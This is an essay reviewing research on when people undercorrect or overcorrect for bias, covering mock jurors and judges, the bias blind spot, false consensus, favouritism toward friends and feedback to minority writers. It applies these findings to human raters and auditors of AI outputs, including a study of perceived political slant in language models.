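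*The smell of bias*, by Stapel, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, reports three studies with 333 students. Some received a blatant warning that the context was biasing their judgement and were asked to correct for it, but the warning didn't name the influence. Others received a conditional warning to correct if they felt that something might be biasing them. Students with the blatant warning corrected in every condition. Those with the conditional warning corrected when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle.

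Research that did not involve Stapel supports part of this result. In the second persuasion experiment by Petty and colleagues, an unconditional instruction led even people with almost no bias to correct, although it named the speaker as the possible cause of bias. Strack and colleagues found that students' judgements of Thomas reversed only when the students had been reminded of the words they heard earlier, which fits the idea that people correct for influences they notice. Schwarz co-authored both that paper and the one with Stapel, so the two are not fully independent.

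Neither experiment compared a blatant warning with a conditional one, so the suggestion that raters should correct only if they feel biased needs a new test before a developer builds it into guidelines. Even if *The smell of bias* is accurate, a conditional warning would spare raters some unnecessary corrections but let a rater who doesn't notice that her politics affect her scores go on favouring her own side.

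## When correcting for an outside influence goes too far, and when it falls short

Courts routinely use blatant warnings. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it and expects them to decide as if they had never heard it. Researchers test such instructions on mock jurors, who read or hear an account of a trial and then give a verdict. Some participants never hear the evidence and so provide a baseline, as in the mock trial by Hatvany and Strack. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applied the flexible correction model to judges' instructions. On this model, the size of jurors' corrections depends on how strongly they believe the evidence swayed them.

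### Mock jurors and judges who correct too little

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in all. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. Telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect, though giving them a reason may have helped. Mock jurors therefore undercorrected on average. Some may still have overcorrected, but this would not be visible in the average because their verdicts would partly cancel out those of jurors who barely corrected.

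Judges might do better, since ruling on evidence is part of their job. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reported experiments on 265 judges at five training conferences. The judges read and ruled on short cases, and only some versions of each case included the inadmissible information.

In one case, a teacher had lost an arm in a road accident. His lawyer had demanded either $175,000 or $10 million during failed settlement talks, and judges read a reminder that such talks are not evidence. In another, a consultant claimed that a film studio had offered him a producer credit, but he had been recorded telling his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Other cases involved an alleged sexual assault at a student party, an injured man with old fraud convictions, and a defendant who had confessed after invoking his right to a lawyer.

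| What judges had to ignore | Judges who never learned of it | Judges who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| Consultant's admission to his lawyer | 55.6% ruled for him | 29.2% ruled for him |
| Complainant's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% convicted |
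| Injured man's fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| Confession | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% convicted |

For the consultant's admission, the sexual history and the fraud convictions, the last column includes only judges who had ruled the information inadmissible, yet it still influenced them. The effect of the fraud convictions was only marginally significant, but a single $10 million award raised the average among judges who knew about the convictions by nearly $200,000.

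The figures for the confession come from a blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011). They fit Wistrich and colleagues' conclusion that judges could ignore a confession of this kind. Judges could also ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds to carry it out. But so few judges convicted without the confession that the case could hardly have revealed overcorrection. A test that can detect both overcorrection and undercorrection needs a baseline rate with room to rise and fall.

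The rulings of judges who admitted the disputed evidence give a rough idea of how much the others corrected. Of the 12 who admitted the consultant's recording, 25% ruled for him. If that rate reflects the recording's full effect, the raw bias was 30.6 percentage points, and the judges who excluded the recording removed only 4.2 points of it. The same calculation for the complainant's sexual history gives a raw bias of 41.4 points and a correction of 12.3. These estimates are probably too high, because the judges who admitted the evidence may have found it more convincing than the others did. They also rest on very small groups, whose verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the judges who excluded the evidence.

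More experienced judges were not clearly better at resisting the influence. Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from the case about the recording, including one who drew an extra box for that answer and ticked it, so they seem to have known that they would struggle.

### Mock jurors who correct too much

The term "overcorrection bias" appears in the subtitle of Sommers and Kassin's (2001) mock-jury study, *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*. The researchers gave participants a trial summary, which for some included an incriminating wiretap. In some versions the judge excluded the wiretap because it was unreliable, and in others because it violated due process, the defendant's right to fair procedures. The researchers also distinguished participants by their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

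Participants ignored the unreliable wiretap but not the one that violated due process. Sommers and Kassin had predicted this because they thought jurors want a just verdict and will use evidence they believe, even if the rules forbid it. Only participants high in need for cognition made the distinction. These participants also showed signs of overcorrection, since those who heard about the unreliable wiretap thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than those who had never heard of it.

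So the reversal appeared in one type of juror, for one of the two reasons, and in estimates of the probability of guilt. It may not have been a correction. Jurors who learned that the prosecutor relied on an unreliable recording might have concluded that she had no better evidence, which people who never heard of the recording had no reason to think. This could also explain why the reversal appeared in careful thinkers, who are more likely to ask why the prosecutor used the recording. A researcher could test this explanation by having the recording come from someone unconnected with the prosecution. If jurors were correcting for its influence, the reversal should remain.

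Wistrich and colleagues cite two more examples of jurors who overcompensated. In one, by Schaefer and Hansen (1990), an instruction to use evidence only for a limited purpose made jurors much less likely to convict. In the other, by Tanford and Cox, jurors learned of a past perjury conviction, were told to limit their use of it, and heard evidence of the suspect's honesty. They convicted far less often than jurors who never learned of the perjury, though the evidence of honesty might explain part of the difference if the other jurors did not hear it.

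*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a summary of two studies, reports that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up favouring the defendant. But it also says that a judge's order to ignore the evidence often strengthens its influence.

*An Overcorrection Framing Effect* found reversals outside the courtroom, with people responding better to "1% impure" than to "99% pure". In one of the three experiments, people had reason to distrust the source, much as jurors in the wiretap study had reason to distrust the recording. In the other two, the prompt could have made people who read "99% pure" think about the 1% that was impure, which could have lowered their opinion even if they weren't trying to correct it. The researchers explain the results through priming, the effect of ideas that a context brings to mind. The experiments show that people's responses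 can reverse, but they are weaker evidence that people deliberately overcorrect.

### Newer preregistered experiments

Most of this research is at least twenty years old and was done before preregistration became common. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked. Two recent projects were preregistered, and both included people who never heard the inadmissible evidence.

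For *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (2024; published in a journal in January 2026), Engel, Golder and Rahal recruited 1,432 Americans online in five preregistered waves. Participants listened to deliberately ambiguous evidence about a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some also heard a wiretap in which he admitted the theft. Others heard a coworker mention the man's conviction for trying to break into an apartment.

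Some participants then heard one of four instructions. The judge told the first group only to disregard the information. The second group also heard that this is difficult and that they should make an effort, and the third heard a legal reason for disregarding it. The fourth could earn a $0.50 bonus by giving the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard the information. The percentages below are calculated from the odds that Engel and colleagues report.

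| What participants heard | Convicted, wiretap | Convicted, earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 56% | 56% |
| The evidence, with no instruction | 94% | 53% |
| The evidence and an order to disregard it | 82% | 45% |
| The evidence and a request to make an effort | About 75% | 40% |
| The evidence and a legal reason to ignore it | 83% | 45% |
| The evidence and the offer of a bonus | 75% | 48% |

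With no instruction to ignore it, the wiretap recording raised the conviction rate by about 38 percentage points. All four instructions reduced this bias significantly. The plain order and the legal reason each removed about 30% of it, and the request to make an effort and the bonus each removed about half. All four groups still convicted significantly more often than people who never heard the recording. This is the clearest evidence of undercorrection in the research on juries.

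Engel and colleagues concluded that, in this case, the earlier conviction did not make participants more likely to convict. They had expected it to and had tried five versions, some with a police officer as the source. Participants therefore had no bias to remove, yet under all four instructions they convicted less often than people who knew nothing of the man's record, which is consistent with unnecessary correction.

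The evidence for that is weak. Only the group asked to make an effort differed significantly from the baseline, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. All four groups were also compared with the same baseline group of roughly 80 people, so if that group happened to convict unusually often, every instruction would seem to have pushed conviction rates too low. None of the four groups convicted significantly less often than participants who heard about the conviction and received no instruction. The pattern resembles the one among careful readers in the second persuasion experiment by Petty and colleagues, but neither study had enough people in each condition to settle the question.

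Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, looked for a way to make instructions to disregard evidence more effective. In their case, a man who had shot someone in a bar fight claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was his old criminal conviction. Their first experiment gave 322 people different combinations of four measures. These were committing in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, advising future jurors on how to do it, hearing the judge explain that old convictions are less relevant, and hearing the defence lawyer question why the prosecution had raised this one. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect, raising the estimated chance of a not-guilty vote from 48% to 60%.

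In the second experiment, with 624 people, those who received all four measures convicted least often, even less often than people who never heard about the conviction. But conviction rates did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.37). The difference between people who received all four measures and those who received only the judge's instruction was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction (p = 0.049).

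Sandberg and colleagues treat the lower conviction rate as a promising sign that the package helps jurors disregard evidence. But the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so the package had no measurable bias to remove. If the package did lower convictions, it may have caused unnecessary correction. Or it may have helped the defence directly, since the lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was weak. Verdicts should be compared with those of people who never heard the evidence, because a researcher who counts every fall in convictions as progress will mistake overcorrection for success.

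Neither project repeated the conditions in which Sommers and Kassin found overcorrection. The reason Engel and colleagues gave for ignoring the wiretap, that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights, did not make his admission less believable. They also did not measure need for cognition. Their results show that overcorrection is not the usual response to damaging evidence, but leave open whether careful people overcorrect for evidence they have stopped believing.

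### What decides the direction

People seem to find it hardest to ignore information they still believe. The consultant really had told his lawyer that he never asked for a credit, and the man on the wiretap really had admitted the theft. A juror who sets such information aside may feel she is knowingly choosing a less accurate verdict. Wistrich and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that people are most likely to succeed in disregarding information when something has destroyed its credibility or at least cast doubt on it.

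Disbelief alone does not produce overcorrection. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) describes the continued influence effect, in which people often keep relying on misinformation after a retraction. Sandberg and colleagues describe experiments by Fein and colleagues in which jurors who had reason to suspect the motives behind incriminating information convicted about as often as people who had never heard it. Discredited information can thus lead to undercorrection, accurate correction or, as in the wiretap study, a reversal.

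Belief also cannot explain why judges managed to ignore the confession. Perhaps they cared more about the right to a lawyer than about the rules protecting settlement talks. Wistrich and colleagues cite research by Fleming, Wegener and Petty suggesting that concern about unfair procedures can lead people to disregard information even when doing so makes their decisions less accurate.

Effort makes corrections larger. In the online experiment, asking participants to make an effort and offering them a bonus reduced the wiretap's influence the most, though participants still removed only about half of it. Asking for effort also produced the lowest conviction rate when there was no bias to remove. If the pattern is real, asking people to try harder helps when the bias is large but does harm when there is none. Distraction should make corrections smaller, and Wistrich and colleagues list it among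 the things that make information harder to disregard.

The reason given for a correction matters mainly because of what people learn from it about the information. In the wiretap study, telling people that the evidence was unreliable worked, but telling them that it violated due process did not. In the online experiment, jurors who heard a constitutional reason did no better than those who heard a plain order. This may be why earlier studies had conflicting results on whether giving reasons helps. Wistrich and colleagues cite one in which an explanation helped jurors ignore evidence and another in which it made them worse at it.

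People also find it harder to ignore information that is vivid or emotional, or that they need to reach a decision. In a 1973 experiment by Sue, Smith and Caldwell, an incriminating tape biased jurors when the other evidence was weak, even if the judge told them to disregard it. The tape made no difference when the other evidence was strong. Outside influences therefore have more effect in ambiguous cases, and the same may be true when raters compare AI outputs of nearly equal quality.

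Overcorrection therefore seems most likely when a careful person strongly wants to be fair and no longer thinks the influence has any value. Apart from the wiretap study, little research has tested this combination directly. An auditor who reads a complaint and then learns that it was false could be in this position. An auditor who accidentally learns which company built a model is more likely to undercorrect, because the company's reputation may seem a useful clue to the model's quality. No experiments on AI outputs support either prediction.

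A rater's political views are harder to classify. The rent-control rater still believes that cities should cap rents, so her opinion resembles the wiretapped admission, which people struggled to ignore. But she may also think her opinion is irrelevant to how well an answer is written, which would make it easier to set aside and easier to overcorrect for.

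## Correcting for one's own preferences, friends and group

The rent-control rater can't imagine her judgment without her politics the way a juror can imagine the trial without the wiretap, because her politics affect which claims seem obvious to her and which seem to need evidence. When she prefers the answer in favour of rent control, she may feel that she has simply noticed it is better argued.

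*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) uses the term naive realism for people's assumption that they see the world as it is and that other open-minded people will see it the same way. People cannot observe how their opinions formed, so they find little bias when they look for it in themselves. They find it more easily in those who disagree with them, because they look for an explanation when a view seems wrong. In the flexible correction model, a rater with this blind spot has a raw bias b, but the bias she believes she has, t, is close to zero, so she corrects very little.

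### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. The difference was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 and 5.85).

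A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport suggests one reason. They thought they were less prone than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves. They did not think this of biases that become obvious later, such as underestimating how long a job will take. The hidden biases were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so Pronin and colleagues could not tell whether hiddenness or embarrassment explained the difference. Raters would probably not notice a political slant in their own ratings, since a rater who scores a pair of outputs and moves on never learns what the gap between the scores should have been.

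Telling people about a bias they have just shown does not seem to help much. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said their ratings had been too generous, while the other 60 said they were accurate or too modest. If about half of the 91 really were better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong.

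The blind spot was only partial in the last study, where students admitted to some bias but saw more in their partners. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the successful student thought the test more valid than the unsuccessful one did. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in these 15 pairs rated the influence of their partner's result on the partner's opinion at 4.30, and the influence of their own result on their own opinion at 3.57.

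A rater who admits to only part of her bias would probably undercorrect, but Pronin and colleagues measured whether people recognised a bias and did not ask anyone to correct for it. The difference between 4.30 and 3.57 could also mean that students exaggerated their partners' bias. Pronin and colleagues think people often look too eagerly for bias in others, which could be a problem when one person checks another's ratings. An auditor who opposes rent control might see a slant in a supporter's fair scores and recommend an unnecessary correction.

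Pronin's later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), adds that people rely heavily on introspection to judge whether they are biased, although bias tends to operate unconsciously. This is another reason to doubt that raters can follow an instruction to correct only if they feel biased.

### A warning about one's own opinions

The students in the persuasion experiments by Petty and colleagues had to set aside their feelings about a speaker. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, instead tested warnings about the effect of people's own opinions on their estimates of what others think. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and later asked what percentage of people would agree with each one.

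Some students first read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate the percentage who agree, and people who disagree usually underestimate it, along with an instruction to try to be as accurate as possible. Others saw the true percentage after each estimate, and another group received both the warning and the true percentages.

| What students received | Average estimate when they agreed | Average estimate when they disagreed | Gap in points |
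|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.7% | 45.0% | 12.7 |
| Warning | 55.0% | 43.0% | 12.0 |
| True percentages | 54.8% | 43.9% | 10.9 |
| Both | 54.8% | 45.7% | 9.1 |

The gap was somewhat smaller in the groups that received help, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The warning gave the direction of the bias and students had every reason to be accurate, yet the gap changed by less than a point among those who received only the warning. Giving students the true percentages reduced their average error from about 22 points to about 19, but did not significantly reduce the influence of their own opinions on their estimates.

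Some of that pull is reasonable. Someone who knows nothing else about a group can treat her own answer as a sample of one. Krueger and Clement compare this to drawing chips from an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue. If every mix is equally likely beforehand and k of n chips drawn are blue, the best estimate of the blue share is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One blue chip raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, so a single answer deserves some weight, but much less once there is other evidence. The estimate is 95.5% with 20 blue chips out of 20 and 90.9% with 19 out of 20, so one chip changes it by only about 4.5 points.

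Another experiment shows that people give their own answer far more weight than a single answer deserves. Krueger and Clement asked 222 students how many people at Stanford had agreed to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who would have agreed themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would have refused. After all of them had learned, in stages, that 20 randomly chosen students had agreed, the gap was still 14.9 points, more than three times what a single answer could justify.

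People also seem not to notice that their estimates lean towards their own answers. In a third experiment, 97 students expected another person's estimate to lean towards that person's answer about as much as the students' own estimates leaned towards theirs. Yet they hardly changed their estimates when they learned that the other person disagreed with them. A later study by Krueger, summarised in Brown University (2000), found that students attributed their own traits to their group even though most said they were not typical students.

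These experiments concern estimates of agreement, and people may correct quality scores differently. The results apply most directly when guidelines ask raters to predict other people's reactions, such as whether most users would find an answer fair. The rent-control rater would probably overestimate how many people share her view, and a warning might not change that.

Warnings did reverse people's judgements in the persuasion experiments. Perhaps those students could separate their dislike of a speaker from their opinion of compulsory exams, whereas Krueger and Clement's students had nothing so distinct to set aside. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

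### Friends and the appearance of fairness

People know who their friends are, so they can see without introspection why others might suspect them of favouritism. In *Being biased against friends to appear unbiased*, Shaw, Choshen-Hillel and Caruso (2018) ran eight studies in which participants imagined workplace decisions. UCLA Anderson Review's *Being Biased against Friends to Appear Unbiased* describes the main scenario. Two employees, Mark and Dan, have the same job and salary, and each has received a $200 bonus. Both have good reviews from colleagues, but Mark's are slightly better. Participants played their boss, who had another $100 and could give it to Mark or to nobody. The table shows how many gave it to Mark.

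| Mark's relationship to the boss | Public decision | Private decision |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 61% | 89% |
| Colleague only | 88% | 87% |

Making the decision public lowered the friend's chance of getting the bonus by 28 percentage points and made no real difference to the other colleague's. If participants had misjudged how biased they were, we would expect them to have withheld the bonus in private too. They seem to have known that Mark deserved it and to have worried about how it would look. Shaw and colleagues also found that participants' reluctance to reward a friend depended on whether they expected others to think it unfair. CBS News' *Being friends with your boss could cost you real money* quotes their conclusion that people will even act against what they privately think is fair to avoid looking biased.

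Participants were right to expect criticism. Nearly 200 people rated the boss's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. When Mark was a friend, they thought it fairer to give the bonus to nobody (5.13) than to give it to him (4.57), although he had earned it. When he was only a colleague, they thought it fairer to give it to him (5.54) than to nobody (4.11).

Participants also looked for ways to avoid the decision. In one experiment, they could give the bonus to the more deserving employee or toss a coin between the two. When the choice was public, only 27% gave it directly to a deserving friend, compared with more than 60% for a deserving colleague. In another experiment, 45% handed the decision to an impartial third party when the deserving employee was a friend, and 8% did so when he was not. A rater who can call two answers a draw can avoid the decision in a similar way, and might do so when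 her own side's answer is slightly better.

The pressure depends on whether people think they are expected to be impartial. When the office had paid for the boss's spare ticket to the musical *Hamilton*, 28% of participants gave it to the deserving friend instead of tossing a coin, compared with 58.5% when the boss had bought it for personal use.

The private results do not prove that people treat friends fairly when nobody is watching. Mark, the friend, always had the better reviews, so a boss who favoured friends and a boss who judged only on merit would both have given him the bonus. Measuring favouritism would have required a version in which the friend had slightly worse reviews. The decisions were also imaginary, and many participants rewarded the friend even in public.

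#### Sincere and strategic overcorrection

A rater overcorrects sincerely when she wants to give the right score but overestimates her bias. She overcorrects strategically when, like the rater who enters a 5 for an answer she thinks deserves a 6, she only wants to look impartial. If a is the amount by which she shifts the gap for the sake of appearances, then:

observed gap = true quality difference + b − c − a + noise

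A rater who sincerely undercorrects for her bias can still overcorrect strategically when others will see her scores. Suppose the rent-control rater's raw bias is 0.8 points, but she notices only part of it and corrects by 0.3. In private, she scores her own side's answer 0.5 points too high. If her manager knows her politics and will read her scores, she might take off another 0.8 to be safe, which leaves the answer 0.3 points too low. A developer who saw only that result might tell her that she overestimates her bias, when she underestimates it.

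Comparing public and private ratings gives an estimate of a, if raters put the same effort into both. None of the studies by Shaw and colleagues involved AI outputs, but their results suggest that auditors are at greater risk of overcorrecting than raters. An auditor often signs her report, and readers can find out that she used to work for the company whose model she examined. If she worries about seeming loyal to it, she may describe a minor fault as a serious one. An anonymous rater has less reason to do this.

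### Feedback to minority writers

People may also treat a group more favourably because they worry about being prejudiced. In *Feedback to minorities* (Harber, 1998), White undergraduates commented on essays that they believed a Black or a White fellow student had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black, but only in their comments on content, which is a matter of judgement, and not in those on mechanics, where the standards are more objective. A second study had the same results.

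According to Macmillan Learning, one participant who believed the essay's writer was White wrote that college work this bad made them want to put their head on the table and cry. No participant who believed the writer was Black was that harsh about the same essay.

Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, later tested public school teachers. They too praised an essay more and criticised it less when the student's name suggested he or she was Black or Latino. Education Week (2012) reports that the researchers believed the teachers were overcompensating to avoid looking biased. Harber warned that many minority students might miss feedback that would help them develop.

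#### Overcorrection or a deliberate aim

Overcompensation is only one explanation for this leniency. The experiments do not show how the evaluators would have treated the two groups without trying to be fair, so they cannot establish whether the evaluators started with a prejudice or how much they corrected for it.

The evaluators may have suspected themselves of prejudice and sincerely overcorrected for it. They may have judged the essay accurately but softened their comments to avoid seeming prejudiced. Or they may have wanted to encourage students they thought faced more discouragement than others. In that last case, they treated the students differently on purpose, not in a failed attempt at equal treatment.

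Harber also considered whether people who expect Black students to write badly hold them to a lower standard, and so praise work they would criticise from someone else. If so, the leniency would come from prejudice rather than from an attempt to correct for it.

Harber argues that the difference between content and mechanics points to social motives, since a more automatic process might have affected both. The difference counts somewhat against the explanation that people applied lower standards, though they may have less room to be lenient about a spelling mistake. It does not help decide between the other three explanations, because anyone who wanted to correct for prejudice, look fair or be encouraging would probably adjust their ratings where the standards were loosest.

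*The positive feedback bias as a response to out-group unfriendliness* reports an experiment in which 66 White women gave spoken feedback on a poor essay to its supposed writer, a Black or White woman or man working with the researchers. An unfriendly Black writer received an especially high proportion of positive comments. The writer's manner has no bearing on the essay's quality, so participants were probably at least partly managing an awkward conversation. A concern with appearances explains this better than a mistaken estimate of one's own prejudice does.

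A researcher could learn more by asking each evaluator for comments to the student and a confidential score. If the comments are more lenient towards Black writers but the scores are equal, the evaluators judged the essays the same way whoever wrote them, and were either encouraging the students or trying to look fair. If the confidential scores also favour Black writers, sincere overcorrection and lower standards become more likely. But people may also want to reassure themselves that they aren't prejudiced, and confidentiality would not remove that motive.

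The researcher could then show evaluators the difference and let them revise their scores. Evaluators who meant to treat both groups equally should want to remove the difference, while those who meant to favour one group should want to keep it. The researcher would need to interpret the revisions with some caution, since Pronin and colleagues found that most people stand by their judgements even after reading about the bias behind them.

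A rater might deliberately give higher scores to outputs that speak well of a group because she thinks earlier models treated it unfairly. If the developer wants the scores to measure only quality, her scores are biased. Advice on estimating her own prejudice would not change them, because she and the developer disagree about what the scores are for.

### Accountability in personnel decisions

Employers face the same uncertainty when they try to prevent discrimination. *The Challenge of Debiasing Personnel Decisions* (Tetlock, Mitchell and Murray, 2008) warns that measures against unconscious stereotyping could overcorrect if managers are less biased than laboratory studies suggest. Managers usually know a lot about the people they assess, want productive teams, and have to answer to others for their decisions. Participants in laboratory studies often judge hypothetical people, and their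 judgments have no consequences.

Their article is a commentary with no new data. All three authors were affiliated with a consulting firm that advised on using stereotyping research in corporate and legal disputes, so they had a professional interest in the argument. But they explain clearly why the size of the raw bias matters.

They imagine two camps predicting how managers will judge equally qualified Black and White candidates for promotion. One camp expects unaccountable managers to rate the Black candidates 1.2 standard deviations lower, and accountable managers to rate them 0.8 lower. The other camp, the sceptics, expects a difference of only 0.2 without accountability, and a slight preference for Black candidates with it.

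A correction of 0.4 would fit both predictions, because it would reduce a bias of 1.2 to 0.8 and turn a bias of 0.2 into an equal bias in the other direction. An employer who does not know the raw bias cannot tell whether a measure that shifts judgements by 0.4 is too weak or too strong. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two camps design a study together and agree in advance which results would change their minds. Trials of anonymous hiring, which remove candidates' names, also help by showing how employers choose when they have no group to correct for.

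Tetlock and colleagues are more optimistic about accountability than the friendship studies would suggest. They cite reviews in which even weak accountability, under the right conditions, reduced overconfidence and other errors. Shaw and colleagues also accept that trying not to look partial often reduces bias. The effect of accountability may depend on what people have to account for. A boss who must explain how she compared the reviews has a reason to read them carefully, but if her colleagues will see only that her friend got the money, she has a reason to withhold it.

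### Which error to expect

People who try to remove a preference of their own seem more likely to undercorrect than to overcorrect. The blind spot studies suggest that they will miss much of the bias, and Krueger and Clement found that even a warning that stated the direction of the bias had little effect. The main evidence for overcorrection comes from the persuasion experiments, which concerned feelings about a particular speaker. None of these studies measured how much people correct a quality judgement for their own politics.

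People are more likely to be too hard on their friends or their own side when they are trying to look impartial. The friendship studies show this most clearly, because the effect disappeared in private. The feedback studies fit the pattern but have too many other possible explanations to be strong support. The rent-control rater would probably favour her own side if she worked anonymously, but might score it too harshly if her colleagues knew her politics and could see her scores.

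## What is known about people who rate and audit AI outputs

No published study seems to have tested either prediction on people who rate language-model outputs, or checked whether asking these raters to set their preferences aside turns a bias towards their own side into a bias against it. Researchers studying AI have instead examined questions such as how far people's opinions affect the labels they give, how slanted they find chatbots' answers and how readily they follow an AI's advice. Their findings help show how biased raters are to begin with and how they respond to outside influences, but almost nothing is known about how much raters correct for their own politics.

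### Labellers with strong opinions

The closest experiments on labelling predate today's chatbots and used text written by people. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2018), Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed a way to measure how the opinions of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, affect their labels. They chose ten controversial topics, including abortion and capital punishment, with four opinionated statements on each, two for either side. Workers would read guidelines with examples, then label each statement as biased or neutral, or say that they didn't know. Afterwards, they would say how far they agreed with a central claim such as "Abortion should be legal". Asking about their opinions first might have made workers self-conscious and led some to correct for them.

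Hube and colleagues expected workers to find statements neutral when they agreed with them. Someone who wants abortion to be illegal, for example, might accept as neutral a sentence that calls it murder. Because each topic has two statements per side, a researcher could estimate a worker's residual bias like this:

residual bias = share of opposing statements she calls biased − share of agreeing statements she calls biased

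A positive result means that the worker favours her own side, and a negative one means that she is harder on it. General strictness largely cancels out. Hube and colleagues cite a study by Yano and others in which conservatives saw more bias than moderates did in both very liberal and very conservative statements. A worker who is strict in this way has high shares on both sides, but the difference between them may still be zero.

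*Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019) found that workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, according to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023). The study also looked for ways to reduce this bias. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) reports that two changes to the task helped: having workers think about the answers others might give, and making them aware of their own possible biases.

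A smaller average bias doesn't rule out overcorrection. Suppose that half the workers have strong opinions and a raw bias of 0.8, while the other half have mild opinions and a raw bias of 0.1. If a reminder leads all of them to correct by 0.4, the average bias falls from 0.45 to 0.05. But the workers with strong opinions still favour their own side by 0.4, and the others are now biased against their own side by 0.3. In the second persuasion experiment by Petty and colleagues, students did correct by about the same amount whether or not they had much bias to remove. Anyone who repeats the labelling experiment with AI outputs should therefore report results separately for workers with strong and mild opinions.

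Thinking about other workers' answers may carry less risk of overcorrection, because a worker who does this doesn't have to guess how biased she is. But it probably leaves some bias in place, since Krueger and Clement found that people's estimates of what others think lean towards their own opinions.

In another labelling study from 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in. These annotators were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The change was a correction if annotators had been misreading ordinary phrases in an unfamiliar dialect, but at least partly an overcorrection if they excused some offensive tweets for fear of seeming prejudiced. The change in labels fits both explanations, but speakers of the dialect could provide a reference by labelling the same tweets. Knowing the dialect also helps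 annotators understand a tweet, so telling them the dialect may have a different effect from only warning them about prejudice.

### Democrats who see a left slant

The largest relevant study of AI outputs is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025). The researchers collected answers to political prompts on 30 topics from 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs. Respondents made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each. The answers were anonymous, so a company's reputation could not sway people directly, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

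Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the AI models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Republicans also saw the slant as stronger.

Democrats reported a slant towards their own side, though the bias blind spot might have led them to miss it. The slant may have been obvious, but they may also have suspected themselves of being too comfortable with left-leaning answers and reported more slant than they saw.

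Let s be the real slant to the left, b the amount by which a Democrat's politics hide it from her, and c the amount she adds to make up for this. Then, ignoring noise:

slant a Democrat reports = s − b + c

A rater's reported slant alone doesn't show whether she overcorrected for her politics. If she reports 0.4, her politics might have lowered her initial estimate by 0.6. She then undercorrected if the real slant is 0.8, because she added back only 0.2, and overcorrected if it is 0.2, because she added back 0.8. She would also report 0.4 if the real slant were 0.4 and she had no bias.

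Other results make it more likely that respondents perceived the slant accurately. Westwood and colleagues report that independents, who have no party loyalty to correct for, also saw a slant on many topics, although many independents lean towards one side. If overcorrection were the main cause, we would also expect Republicans to play down a left slant to avoid seeming partisan, but they reported more of it than Democrats did. Some of the answers were plainly one-sided. Harrison describes one from an Alibaba model that argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents saw it as left-leaning, and a Democrat would probably not need to overcorrect to agree.

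When Westwood and colleagues prompted models to be neutral, people saw less slant, so their judgements depended on what the answers contained. But a Democrat who overcorrects would also report less slant once an answer stopped sounding like her own side.

The study measured how slanted people find the models, which didn't require separating these explanations. A follow-up could separate them by adding mirrored pairs that lean equally far to the left and the right, and telling a random half of respondents to set their politics aside. If uninstructed Democrats rate the two sides of these pairs as equally slanted, their judgements of real models are probably accurate too. If they rate the left-leaning side as more slanted, they already judge it too harshly. If they rate it as less slanted but instructed Democrats rate it as more slanted, the instruction has caused overcorrection.

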